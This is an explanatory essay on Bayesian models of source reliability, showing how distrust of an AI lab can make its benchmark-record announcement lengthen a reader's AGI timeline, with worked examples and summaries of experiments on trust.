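# How distrust of a source can reverse a Bayesian update, and what this implies for AI labs' benchmark announcements

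## Reports, likelihood ratios and the direction of an update

An AI lab announces that its newest model has set a record on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One reader concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is nearer than they had thought, while another concludes that it is further away. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. Each reader has an AGI timeline, a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. Its median is the date by which the reader thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. After the announcement, the first reader's median moves earlier and the second reader's moves later.

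Depending on what they believe about the lab, the second reader may be reasoning correctly when they treat a record score as evidence of slow progress, rather than just giving the announcement little weight. They may be using the same rule of probability as the first reader. Philosophers have built several models of how a listener should treat a source of doubtful reliability. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares two prominent ones, by Bovens and Hartmann and by Olsson. The models make different assumptions about the source, but both use Bayes' rule.

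### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects a person's belief in a hypothesis before some piece of evidence (the prior) with the belief they should hold after it (the posterior). The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 is the same as odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Then

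posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real counts. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died are 2.4 to 272.6, or about 0.0088. People aged at least 75 made up 57% of those who died and only 5.6% of those who lived, so learning that the person was in this age group has a likelihood ratio of about 10. This raises the odds tenfold to about 0.089, which is a probability of 0.082. A direct count gives the same probability, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people in that age group died.

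The direction of an update depends only on the likelihood ratio, because odds and probabilities rise and fall together. Belief in the hypothesis rises if the ratio is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. The prior affects only how far the probability moves. For example, a ratio of 4 raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.50, but raises 0.95 only to 0.99. A person who is already certain does not update at all.

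If the announcement lengthened the second reader's timeline and they followed Bayes' rule, they must have thought the announcement more probable if AGI is far off than if it is close. A low prior cannot make evidence for near AGI count against it, so the most natural explanation, that the reader started out doubting AGI was near, does not explain the direction of the update, though they may well have had that doubt.

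### The fast path and the slow path

A toy example can express such shifts in years. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. On the fast path, AGI arrives at a constant rate of 0.15 a year, so the probability that it has not arrived after t years is exp(−0.15t). This means about a 14% chance of arrival in any given year, if it has not arrived already. On the slow path, the rate is 0.02 a year, or about a 2% chance. These rates, and all the probabilities the example assigns to the two paths, are illustrations rather than estimates.

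A person certain of the fast path has a median of 4.6 years from now, and a person certain of the slow path one of 34.7 years. Somebody who gives the fast path a probability q has to average the two curves, and their median is the t that solves

q·exp(−0.15t) + (1 − q)·exp(−0.02t) = 0.5.

The equation has no simple general solution, but it can be solved by trial and error. For q = 0.50, the median is about 10.9 years, with the fast term contributing 0.098 and the slow term 0.402. For q = 0.20, it is about 24.0 years, and the fast term contributes only 0.005. On the fast path, AGI would almost certainly have arrived by then, so nearly all of the remaining probability that it hasn't arrived comes from the slow path. A higher q always means an earlier median, so in this example the announcement lengthens their timeline exactly when it lowers their belief in the fast path.

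### Discounting, ignoring and reversal

Suppose a reader at q = 0.20 hears a report, meaning a source's statement that a claim is true. Here the report is the lab's announcement of its score. Someone who trusted the lab completely would consider this announcement four times as probable on the fast path as on the slow one. The reader may assign a different likelihood ratio, and their response depends on which one they assign. All numbers here are invented.

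| Response to the report | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast path afterwards | Median afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 4 | 0.50 | 10.9 years |
| Discounting | 1.5 | 0.27 | 20.1 years |
| Ignoring | 1 | 0.20 | 24.0 years |
| Reversal | 0.5 | 0.11 | 28.9 years |

A listener who discounts a report updates toward it, but less far than they would if they trusted the source. A listener who reverses updates away from the report. People often blur the two in everyday talk, moving from "taking it with a grain of salt" to "if they say so, it's probably false". Under one common sort of distrust, however, discounting never becomes reversal, however strong it is, and the algebra shows why.

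In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) model a person who is unsure whether a signal really comes from the process that supposedly generated it. That person updates on a mix of the stated process, with weight τ (the degree of trust), and some other process, with weight 1 − τ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab taken at its word would make the announcement with probability 0.8 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path. The reader gives half the weight to the possibility that the announcement comes from a publicity routine that produces one half the time on either path. The two probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.86. If trust falls to a tenth, the ratio drops to 1.13. Distrust of this kind can weaken the update but never reverse it, because the publicity routine adds the same positive amount to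 the top and bottom of the ratio, which moves it towards 1 but not below.

For the likelihood ratio to fall below 1, the reader needs a different belief about the other process. Say they think it produces record announcements with probability 0.3 on the fast path and 0.9 on the slow one, perhaps because a lab making little real progress has more need of a headline. At half trust, the mixture comes to 0.55 on both paths, and the reader ignores the announcement. With any less trust, the ratio is below 1 and the reader updates toward the slow path. The direction of the update therefore depends on both how much the reader distrusts the source and what they think it does when it isn't being straightforward.

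Noor and Yang's formula also implies that a more impressive claim, such as a record score, can move a distrustful reader less than a modest one, at least if the publicity routine produces both kinds of claim equally readily. For a fully trusting reader only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.2. For the half-trusting reader with the publicity routine in mind, the rarer announcement has a ratio of only 1.12, against 1.86 for the more ordinary one, because a startling announcement is more likely to have come from the routine. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that it suggests a scam.

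### Claims and the facts behind them

All these probabilities concern the announcement, not the score. The physicist E. T. Jaynes insists on this distinction in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), in a passage that the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. His example is a report of a phenomenal feat of extrasensory perception. A person who hears the report learns only that a researcher claims the feat took place under proper safeguards. Jaynes adds that if our prior probability for the claim is lower than our prior probability that someone is deceiving us, hearing the claim has the opposite effect from the one intended.

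Jaynes's requirement that the claim be less probable than deception doesn't work as a condition for reversal, because it compares two priors instead of two likelihoods. Suppose a listener assigns a probability of 0.1 to a claim and 0.3 to the source being a deceiver who would assert it whether or not it is true. Otherwise, the source is honest and well informed. These numbers meet Jaynes's requirement, but the source is certain to assert the claim if it is true and has a 0.3 chance of asserting it if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.3, and the listener's belief in the claim rises from 0.10 to 0.27.

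An anonymous comment under the post identifies the error but then claims too much. The commenter argues that even a deceitful opponent's assertion should never lower one's belief, because silence is safer than risking exposure when the claim is false, and so the opponent is always at least slightly more likely to assert it when it is true. The commenter is right to compare the probability of the assertion in the two cases, but "never" rests on a guess about how deceivers behave. That guess is probably good for many of them, but the rules of probability don't require it. A listener who has reason to think a particular source behaves differently can lower their belief in the claim without making an error.

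If an announcement would lower a reader's belief in the fast path, its absence must raise that belief, because the prior has to equal the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the reader with q = 0.20 expects an announcement with probability 0.3 on the fast path and 0.6 on the slow path. An announcement would lower q to 0.11 and put the median at 28.9 years, while no announcement would raise q to 0.30 and put the median at about 18.5 years. Someone who would push their AGI forecast back equally whether or not a lab announced a record is not following Bayes' rule, whatever they believe about the lab.

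### Two readers and one announcement

Reversal describes one person's update relative to the direction in which a report points. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) provides terms for cases with two people, like the opening one. Contrary updating occurs when two people see the same data and one raises their belief in a hypothesis while the other lowers it. If the person who raises it started with the stronger belief, the two end further apart, which is called belief divergence or belief polarization.

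In the running example, a reader at 0.50 with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves to 0.80, while a reader at 0.20 with a ratio of 0.5 moves to 0.11. Their medians shift from 10.9 and 24.0 years to about 6.1 and 28.9, which widens the gap between them from 13 years to nearly 23. Contrary updating does not always widen the gap. If the reader at 0.50 had a ratio of 0.25 and the reader at 0.20 had a ratio of 4, they would swap forecasts and the gap would stay the same. If both readers had ratios below 1, they would move in the same direction, so there would be no contrary updating.

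Contrary updating can also occur without a report. Jern and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead. Alice believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. Nobody has made a claim for either of them to reverse. They agree about the position and disagree only about who is playing white, which determines whether the position is evidence for Smith or for Jones being the stronger player.

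Jern and colleagues draw such situations as Bayes nets, diagrams in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a table that lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it. The smallest useful net has two nodes, with an arrow from a hypothesis to a piece of data. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is which of two diseases a patient has, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the data are a test result that has probability 0.9 under the first disease and 0.1 under the second. The likelihood ratio is 9, and a doctor who sees that result should raise the probability of the first disease from 0.6 to 0.93.

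A second doctor who starts at 0.1 and accepts the same table also has a ratio of 9, so her belief rises too. *Closing the "consensus gap" by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Cook, 2016) illustrates the same point with a two-node net in which the evidence has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. The evidence raises a prior of 0.4 to 0.73, and it would not lower any other prior. The result extends beyond two-valued hypotheses. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) recounts a 2013 proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that two Bayesians who disagree about a single quantity with finitely many possible values cannot diverge after seeing the same public signal. Their theorem also assumes that both people agree on how probable the signal is under each value.

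Letting the two readers of the announcement hold different conditional probability tables would explain too much, because any pair of reactions could then be rational. Jern and colleagues therefore require people to share the same diagram and tables, and let them differ only in their priors for nodes without parents. Under that restriction, a network whose only arrow runs from the true path to the announcement cannot explain both readers' reactions. It needs a third node with its own route to the announcement, like the colour of Smith's pieces in the chess game. For a lab's announcement, the natural candidate is the lab's reliability.

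## The Bovens–Hartmann model of a source that may be answering at random

A node for the lab's reliability can explain the second reader's reaction only if unreliable labs behave in certain ways. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable source answers at random. Their sources are scientific instruments, but they apply the same idea to witnesses in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). On this assumption, a report can never lower a listener's belief in the claim it makes. But it can lower their belief in something the same source said earlier, which can be enough to lengthen a timeline.

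### One report

In its simplest form, the network has three nodes: whether the claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and whether the source says that the claim is true. Arrows run from the first two to the third. The listener starts with a probability h that the claim is true and a probability r that the source is reliable, and treats the two as independent. A reliable source says yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. An unreliable source is a randomising source, which says yes with probability a whether or not the claim is true. With a = 0.5, its answer is equivalent to a fair coin toss. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the same three nodes to model how the strength of an argument depends on who makes it.

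The source is either always right or answering at random. The number r is the listener's probability that the source is always right, not the share of its answers that are right.

If the claim is true, the listener can hear a yes in two ways. The source may be reliable, with probability r, or it may be unreliable and happen to say yes, with probability a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can say yes. The likelihood ratio is therefore

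(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r)) = 1 + r / (a(1 − r)).

Since r cannot be negative, the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the listener is certain that the source is unreliable. Noor and Yang's publicity routine weakened a report in the same way.

Suppose a claim has h = 0.4 and its source has a = 0.5. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented unless they come from a named work.) If r = 0.6, the ratio is 4 and belief in the claim rises to 0.73. If r = 0.1, the ratio is 1.22 and belief rises to 0.45. Even at r = 0.01, belief still rises, to 0.405. So a listener who thinks a distrusted source is guessing should discount its reports but never reverse them.

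A higher a also makes the report weaker evidence. An unreliable lab probably announces good news more than half the time, and with a = 0.95 the listener at r = 0.6 ends up with a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.73. At the limit, a = 1, the source is a promoting source, like the deceiver in the example against Jaynes's condition. The ratio is then 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 if the listener has any trust in the source.

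In the running example, the lab announces a score, but the reader wants to know about the fast path. Bovens and Hartmann's original network handles this with a fourth node, a test consequence of the hypothesis, which has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false. The source now reports on the test consequence, and the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis becomes

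(rp + a(1 − r)) / (rq + a(1 − r)).

In Bovens and Hartmann's example, h, r and a are all 0.5, p is 0.75 and q is 0.25. A positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.625. The ratio is above 1 whenever p is greater than q and the listener has any trust in the source. However much two readers who share this network disagree about h and r, a single favourable announcement will move both of them toward the fast path. The model therefore doesn't explain the second reader, at least if the announcement is the lab's only statement.

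### What a claim does to trust

The same report is also evidence about the source. A reliable source says yes only if the claim is true, which has probability h, while an unreliable one says yes with probability a. The likelihood ratio for reliability is therefore h/a, and after a yes the listener's trust in the source should be

hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

A claim lowers the listener's trust in its source exactly when h, the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing it, is less than a, the probability that a randomising source would assert it.

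For the listener with h = 0.4, r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, trust falls from 0.60 to 0.55 while belief in the claim rises from 0.40 to 0.73. Bayes' rule requires both changes, though they may look inconsistent. The claim is somewhat surprising, which slightly lowers trust in the source, but the source is still reliable enough for its report to support the claim.

Two listeners can also draw opposite conclusions about the source from the same report. Suppose both start with r = 0.6, but one gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.2. The first listener's trust rises to 0.68 and the second's falls to 0.38, although both now believe the claim more than they did, the first at 0.90 and the second at 0.50.

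If unreliable labs nearly always announce good news, an announcement raises the reader's trust only if they already thought the claim very likely. With a = 0.9, even a claim that the reader thinks 80% likely lowers their trust slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. Such a reader will trust a lab less with each plausible announcement, because they would expect the same announcements from a lab that reports success regardless of its results.

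Bovens and Hartmann also consider how a source can regain trust. In their example, an archaeologist tests a technique for dating artefacts on objects with dates chiselled into them. Because the dates are already known, h = 1 and each correct report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 1/a. With a = 0.5, two correct reports raise trust from 0.10 to 0.31, and the probability of the next claim with h = 0.4 then rises to 0.56 instead of 0.45. A reader could test a lab in the same way, using past scores that outsiders have reproduced. This helps much less if a is high, because an unreliable lab would probably have made the same claims anyway. With a = 0.95, two confirmed scores raise trust only from 0.10 to 0.11.

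### How a second claim can undo the first

After a report, belief in the claim has a simple relation to trust. If the source is reliable, the claim is certainly true. If it is unreliable, the report is worthless and the listener should go back to their prior. Writing t for trust after the report, belief in the claim is therefore

t + (1 − t)h.

This gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.73 in the example. It also means that if the listener later loses trust in the source for some other reason, their belief in the claim has to fall too.

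Suppose a lab first claims that its new model has set a record on a coding benchmark under fair conditions, and the reader gives this claim a prior of h₁ = 0.4. The lab then claims that it can train its next model at a hundredth of the usual cost, and the reader gives this a prior of h₂ = 0.05. The reader treats the two claims as independent and still uses r = 0.6 and a = 0.5.

A reliable lab makes both claims only if both are true, with probability h₁h₂ = 0.02. An unreliable lab makes both with probability a² = 0.25. Trust after both reports is therefore

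rh₁h₂ / (rh₁h₂ + (1 − r)a²) = 0.012 / 0.112 = 0.11.

Belief in the first claim is now 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4 = 0.46, down from 0.73. Belief in the second claim has risen from 0.05 to 0.15.

Each claim, if true, would make the fast path more likely. Suppose the reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.1 if both claims are false, and adds 0.4 if the first is true and 0.1 if the second is true.

| | Trust in the lab | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Fast path | Median |
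|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either report | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.265 | 20.5 years |
| After claim 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 14.3 years |
| After claim 2 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 18.6 years |

The second report makes the reader more confident of a breakthrough in training costs, but it moves their median more than four years later. The update is reversed for the fast path, though not for the lab's new claim, because doubt about the benchmark record lowers the reader's confidence in the fast path more than the new claim raises it.

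Trust in the lab falls if h₂ is below 0.5, but with these weights the fast path becomes less probable only if h₂ is below about 0.31. Between the two values, the new claim adds more support for the fast path than the old claim loses. A claim is therefore most likely to backfire when the reader finds it very hard to believe and the lab's earlier claims already carry a lot of weight in the forecast.

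This lets two readers react in opposite directions while sharing the same network and tables. Suppose a second reader agrees with the first about everything except the training claim, to which they give a prior of 0.8. After the benchmark claim, this reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.47 and has a median of 11.7 years. The training claim raises their trust in the lab, and their probability rises to 0.51 and their median falls to 10.6 years. The two readers' medians were 2.6 years apart before the training claim and are 8 years apart after it.

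However, this kind of reversal cannot push belief in a claim below the prior, no matter how many absurd things the lab goes on to say, because that belief is a weighted average of certainty and the prior. In the example, the median can return towards 20.5 years but not go beyond it. A reader whose forecast is longer than it was before the lab said anything must therefore believe something about the lab other than that it may be answering at random.

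Bovens and Hartmann found a closely related effect with a single hypothesis. An instrument gives a positive report on one test consequence and then another on a second test consequence, each with probabilities p and q as before. The second report lowers belief in the hypothesis exactly when

a(1 − r)(a − p − q) > rpq.

This can happen only if a is greater than p + q, which means that an unreliable instrument readily gives positive reports while the consequences are rare even if the hypothesis is true. With h = 0.4, r = 0.6, a = 0.5, p = 0.2 and q = 0.02, belief goes from 0.40 to 0.50 after the first report and back to 0.45 after the second. Two record scores on different benchmarks could have this effect on a reader who thinks real records are rare but announcing one is easy. Bovens and Hartmann also show that the second report never lowers belief if it comes from a different, independent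 instrument, so it matters whether the second record comes from the same lab.

Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second positive report on the *same* consequence always adds support, even if it comes from the same instrument. If the lab in the example repeated its benchmark claim instead of making a new one, trust would rise from 0.55 to 0.71 and belief in the claim from 0.73 to 0.82. The model assumes that an unreliable source makes a new random choice for each report, so it is unlikely to keep giving the same answer. This assumption is reasonable for an instrument that takes a new reading each time, but much less so for a press office, which can easily repeat itself. A reader who applied the model literally would end up convinced by repetition.

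The reversal also depends on the reader remembering why they believed the first claim. A reader who had raised their belief in it to 0.73, then forgotten that the lab was their only source, would keep it at 0.73 when their trust in the lab fell sharply. Their belief in the fast path would then rise slightly after the second claim, from 0.40 to 0.41. People probably often do this, since they tend to remember conclusions better than where they got them, but the model assumes that readers never forget their sources.

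### Whether people revise their trust in this way

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues tested the model's two predictions, that the source affects belief in the claim and that the claim affects trust in the source. They also compared the model with one by Erik Olsson (a co-author of the paper) and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be worse than random, in which case its word counts as evidence for the opposite.

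Participants read short scenarios that paired an expected or unexpected claim with a reliable or unreliable source. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. An earlier report of the first two experiments, by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) under the same title, lists the other pairs of sources, including a professional baker and an oven salesperson on commission, and a retired meteorologist and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. Each participant saw the same combination of claim and source type, one of four, for every topic.

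In Experiments 1a and 2a, participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. In 1b and 2b, other participants rated how reliable the source was, before and after hearing its claim. Experiments 1a and 1b recruited largely through university mailing lists in Lund, and 2a and 2b through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

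| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Average change (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99 | Belief, reliable source | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) |
| 1a | 99 | Belief, unreliable source | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) |
| 2a | 79 | Belief, reliable source | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
| 2a | 79 | Belief, unreliable source | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| 1b | 131 | Trust, expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) |
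| 1b | 131 | Trust, unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, expected claim | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, unexpected claim | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

People seem to judge a source by how plausible its claims are, even if they know almost nothing else about it. The evidence is better for gains in trust than for losses, since the last result is compatible with no change. This may be because the second sample did not find the unexpected claims very surprising. Collins and colleagues report an average initial rating for these claims of 2.96 in Experiment 1a but 4.31 in Experiment 2a. If a rating of 5 corresponds roughly to a probability of 0.5, and people think of an unreliable source as a coin toss, the model predicts only a small loss of trust from claims so close to the threshold.

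The drop in belief after hearing from an unreliable source is a bigger problem for Bovens and Hartmann's model, which allows no drop. The drop was clear in both samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Collins and colleagues conclude that the Olsson–Angere model fits their participants better, and that people need very little information to treat a source as worse than random.

The design doesn't exclude another explanation. Participants first saw the claim with no source attached, and they may have given it some credit simply because somebody had asserted it. Suppose a reader has a prior of 0.4 and treats the anonymous claim as a report from a source with r = 0.3 and a = 0.5. Their belief rises to 0.55. When they learn that the speaker is a five-year-old, they lower r to 0.05, and their belief falls to 0.42. This is still above the prior, so the reader never treated the child's word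 as evidence against the claim. To distinguish this from a true reversal, an experiment would need to measure what people believed before anybody had asserted the claim to them. Some of the unreliable sources also had an obvious motive to sell something, so participants may not have thought of them as answering at random.

Experiment 3 came closest to the example of the lab with two claims. Collins and colleagues recruited 416 people on Mechanical Turk and never mentioned reliability to them. One group read that a source had said something expected, and another that it had said something unexpected. Both groups then read a second claim from the same source, meant to be neutral, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. A third group read only the neutral claim. Participants rated how convincing the neutral claim was. The average rating was 0.64 points higher after an expected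 first claim than after an unexpected one (0.24 to 1.05). An unexpected first claim lowered the rating by 0.56 points compared with no first claim (0.12 to 0.98), though Collins and colleagues treat this comparison as inconclusive because the standardised effect might be negligibly small. An expected first claim made little difference compared with no first claim.

So an implausible claim can make another claim by the same source less credible, even when nobody prompts people to think about trust. The implausible claim came first here and second in the lab example, but the order makes no difference for a perfect Bayesian. This experiment doesn't show whether people will go back and revise a belief they have already formed.

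Collins and colleagues also say that the low ratings after an unexpected claim suggest a source that is worse than random. This seems wrong, because the randomising model predicts the same pattern. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the probability of a neutral claim rises from 0.5 to 0.80 if the source has said nothing else. If the source has already made a claim with a prior of 0.05, the neutral claim's probability still rises, but only to 0.57.

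The experiments support the model's account of trust better than its account of distrust. They were also about coughs, ovens and nightclubs, on which few participants are likely to have had strong views. People with a stake in the subject might well respond differently.

### When a reliable source makes mistakes

The assumption that a reliable source is perfect makes the update larger, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Suppose instead that a reliable source says yes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. For the listener with h = 0.4, r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.85, and belief rises to 0.65 instead of 0.73. The ratio stays above 1 as long as a reliable source is more likely to say yes to a true claim than to a false one.

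Allowing for mistakes has a larger effect on trust. A perfect source would assert the training-cost claim with probability 0.05, while a fallible one would do so with probability 0.14, since it might be honestly wrong. An implausible claim is therefore weaker evidence that the source is unreliable. In the two-claim example, belief in the benchmark record now rises from 0.40 to 0.65 after the first report and falls to 0.52 after the second, a smaller drop than before.

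Assuming that a reliable source is never wrong also causes a problem when a source changes its mind. If a lab says that a claim is true and later says that it is false, it can't be perfectly reliable, so trust in it drops to zero and belief in the claim returns to its prior. Under the original model, a lab that corrects an error in a published score would therefore lose all credibility. A model that allows for honest mistakes avoids this problem and is probably better for judging real organisations.

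### When reliability depends on the hypothesis

For AI labs, it is harder to defend the assumption that a source's reliability is independent of whether its claim is true. A reader may well think that a lab needs to exaggerate only if its model is weak. Bovens and Hartmann examine this kind of link using what they call an auxiliary theory, a theory of why the instrument works that may be more probable if the hypothesis is true.

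Suppose the reader thinks that the lab is reliable with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. With h = 0.4, the reader's average trust in the lab is still 0.6. The report now raises belief in the claim to only 0.68, compared with 0.73 under independence, because the lab is more likely to be unreliable if the claim is false, and an unreliable lab may assert it anyway. Bovens and Hartmann find that this dependence tends to strengthen the report instead if the claim has a low prior or if an unreliable source seldom says yes.

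They also describe a case in which an expert offers a theory that makes the listener trust the instrument more, but the theory is tied to the hypothesis, and a positive report leaves the listener less convinced than if they had never asked the expert. In the example, raising the 0.9 to 0.95 increases average trust to 0.62, yet belief after the report is 0.68, below the 0.73 reached by a reader whose trust is 0.60 and who assumes independence.

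In this model, a yes from the source can't lower the probability of the reported claim. If the claim is true, a reliable source always says yes and an unreliable one says yes with probability a, so the overall probability of a yes is at least a. If the claim is false, a reliable source never says yes, so the overall probability is at most a. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 1, even if the source's reliability is correlated with the claim's truth.

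The result is different for a further hypothesis such as the fast path. In their analysis of auxiliary theories, Bovens and Hartmann assume for simplicity that the test consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true. Without that assumption, a single announcement can reverse the update. Suppose a record score has probability 0.4 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path. The lab is reliable with probability 0.9 on the fast path but only 0.3 on the slow path, perhaps because slow progress puts it under pressure to impress investors. An unreliable lab announces a record with probability 0.8, whatever its model scored.

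An announcement then has probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44 on the fast path and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 on the slow path, a likelihood ratio of 0.71. A reader who initially gives the fast path a probability of 0.20 lowers it to 0.15, and their median moves from 24.0 to 26.8 years. But their belief that the lab has actually achieved a record rises from 0.24 to 0.37.

This reader thinks that unreliable labs announce records twice as often as labs on the fast path achieve them, and that unreliable labs are more common if progress is slow. They do not think that the lab's announcement is evidence against the score it reports.

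## Honesty, competence and sources believed to mislead

Some readers distrust a lab so much that they take its claim of a record score as evidence that there was no record. These readers must think the lab is an inverting source, meaning one that is more likely to make a claim when the claim is false than when it is true. Hahn and colleagues point out that this reaction can follow from Bayes' rule, since a statement from someone we believe to be a liar should make the opposite more probable. However, not every dishonest source is inverting.

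Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a wary customer takes as a sign that it is worse. This makes sense if the dealer recommends whichever car he most wants to get rid of. A dealer who calls every car on the lot excellent is a promoting source, and the customer should ignore his praise rather than do the opposite of what he recommends, even if the customer distrusts both dealers equally.

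### A source that can be worse than chance

The model by Olsson and Angere that fitted Collins and colleagues' participants best allows for inverting sources. It is the basis of Laputa, a computer simulation of people who investigate a question and tell each other what they think. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, Olsson (2013) gives each simulated listener a probability distribution, called the trust function, over ρ, the chance that a source is right. ρ can be anything from 0 to 1. A source with ρ = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and one with ρ = 0 is always wrong. Bovens and Hartmann's listeners, by contrast, sort sources into perfect ones and random ones.

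For a single report, only the mean of the trust function matters. If m is the mean and h is the listener's prior for the claim, then after the source says yes, belief in the claim should be

hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)).

The likelihood ratio is m/(1 − m), so the report lowers belief exactly when m is below 0.5. For a listener with h = 0.4, belief rises to 0.61 if m is 0.7, stays at 0.40 if m is 0.5, and falls to 0.29 if m is 0.38. (Numbers that don't come from a named work are again invented.)

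As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, expected claims raise the listener's trust and surprising ones lower it. If the source can be worse than chance, distrust can reinforce itself. When a distrusted source asserts something the listener already doubts, the listener doubts it more and trusts the source less, so the source's next report pushes them further in the opposite direction. The listener can become certain that the source is dishonest without ever confirming that any of its claims was a lie.

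Yet the model gives a listener little protection against a liar they initially trust. Suppose a listener has h = 0.5 and a trust function that rises in a straight line from zero at ρ = 0, so m is 0.67. A source that always lies asserts the same false claim three times. If the listener updates belief and trust separately after each report, as Laputa's listeners do, their belief in the claim rises to 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.90, and m rises to 0.75. A listener with no other information about the claim can't tell whether the source always lies or always tells the truth.

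If the same listener instead hears two separate claims and learns from outside checks that both were false, m falls to 0.50 after the first check and 0.40 after the second. According to the model, the listener should then treat the source's next report as evidence against what it claims.

This may be a mistake, because a promoting source would have made both false claims too. In Laputa, a source is as likely to say yes to a true claim as to say no to a false one. A promoting source breaks this assumption, since it always says yes to true claims and never says no to false ones. Olsson notes that the assumption simplifies the calculations and can be relaxed.

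Suppose a lab has claimed success on ten projects, and outsiders later find that only two succeeded, so its claims have been right 20% of the time. If the lab then claims success on an eleventh project, a reader who starts with a prior of 0.2 and puts m = 0.2 into Olsson's formula will lower their belief in its success to 0.06. But if the lab would have claimed success whatever the outcome, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 0.2. A poor record of claims is a reason to ignore the next one, but to justify reversal the reader also needs evidence about how the lab behaves when a project has succeeded, because a lab whose claims invert the truth would tend to deny its successes or keep quiet about them.

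### Distrust within a group

Olsson used Laputa to simulate many people with such trust functions talking to each other. The program generated 1,000 groups whose members started out slightly inclined to believe a true claim, and he ran each group for ten rounds. Nobody could investigate the claim themselves, and everybody heard everybody else. In the first set of runs, people trusted each other and argued only for what they believed. Nearly all of them ended up close to certain that the claim was true.

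He then varied whether people trusted each other and whether they argued for what they believed or for the opposite.

| | Listeners trust the speakers | Listeners distrust the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers argue for what they believe | The shared view strengthens | The group splits |
| Speakers argue for the opposite | The group splits | The shared view strengthens |

Olsson calls the strengthening "polarization", following social psychologists, and the split "divergence". The most surprising result is in the bottom right, where people constantly lie to each other but, because everyone expects it, they infer the truth by reversing what they hear. Groups split when trust doesn't match behaviour, including when honest people wrongly take each other for liars.

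The evidence for the splits is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. The program's summary pooled final beliefs from all the groups, so it could not show whether any one group had split. Olsson relied partly on watching individual groups on the screen.

He also followed two people step by step. Both were inclined to believe the claim and said only what they believed, but each had a mean trust of 0.38 in the other. One became certain the claim was true and the other that it was false.

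A simplified version with fixed trust shows how this happens. Suppose the first person's belief in the claim starts at 0.75 and the second's at 0.60. Each argues for the claim if their belief is at least 0.58, and against it if their belief is at most 0.42. Both begin by arguing for the claim. Each treats the other's argument as evidence against the claim, so their beliefs fall to 0.65 and 0.48. Only the first person is still confident enough to speak, and when they argue for the claim again, the second person's belief falls to 0.36. The second person now argues against the claim, and the first, who distrusts them, goes back up to 0.75. From then on, every argument moves their beliefs further apart.

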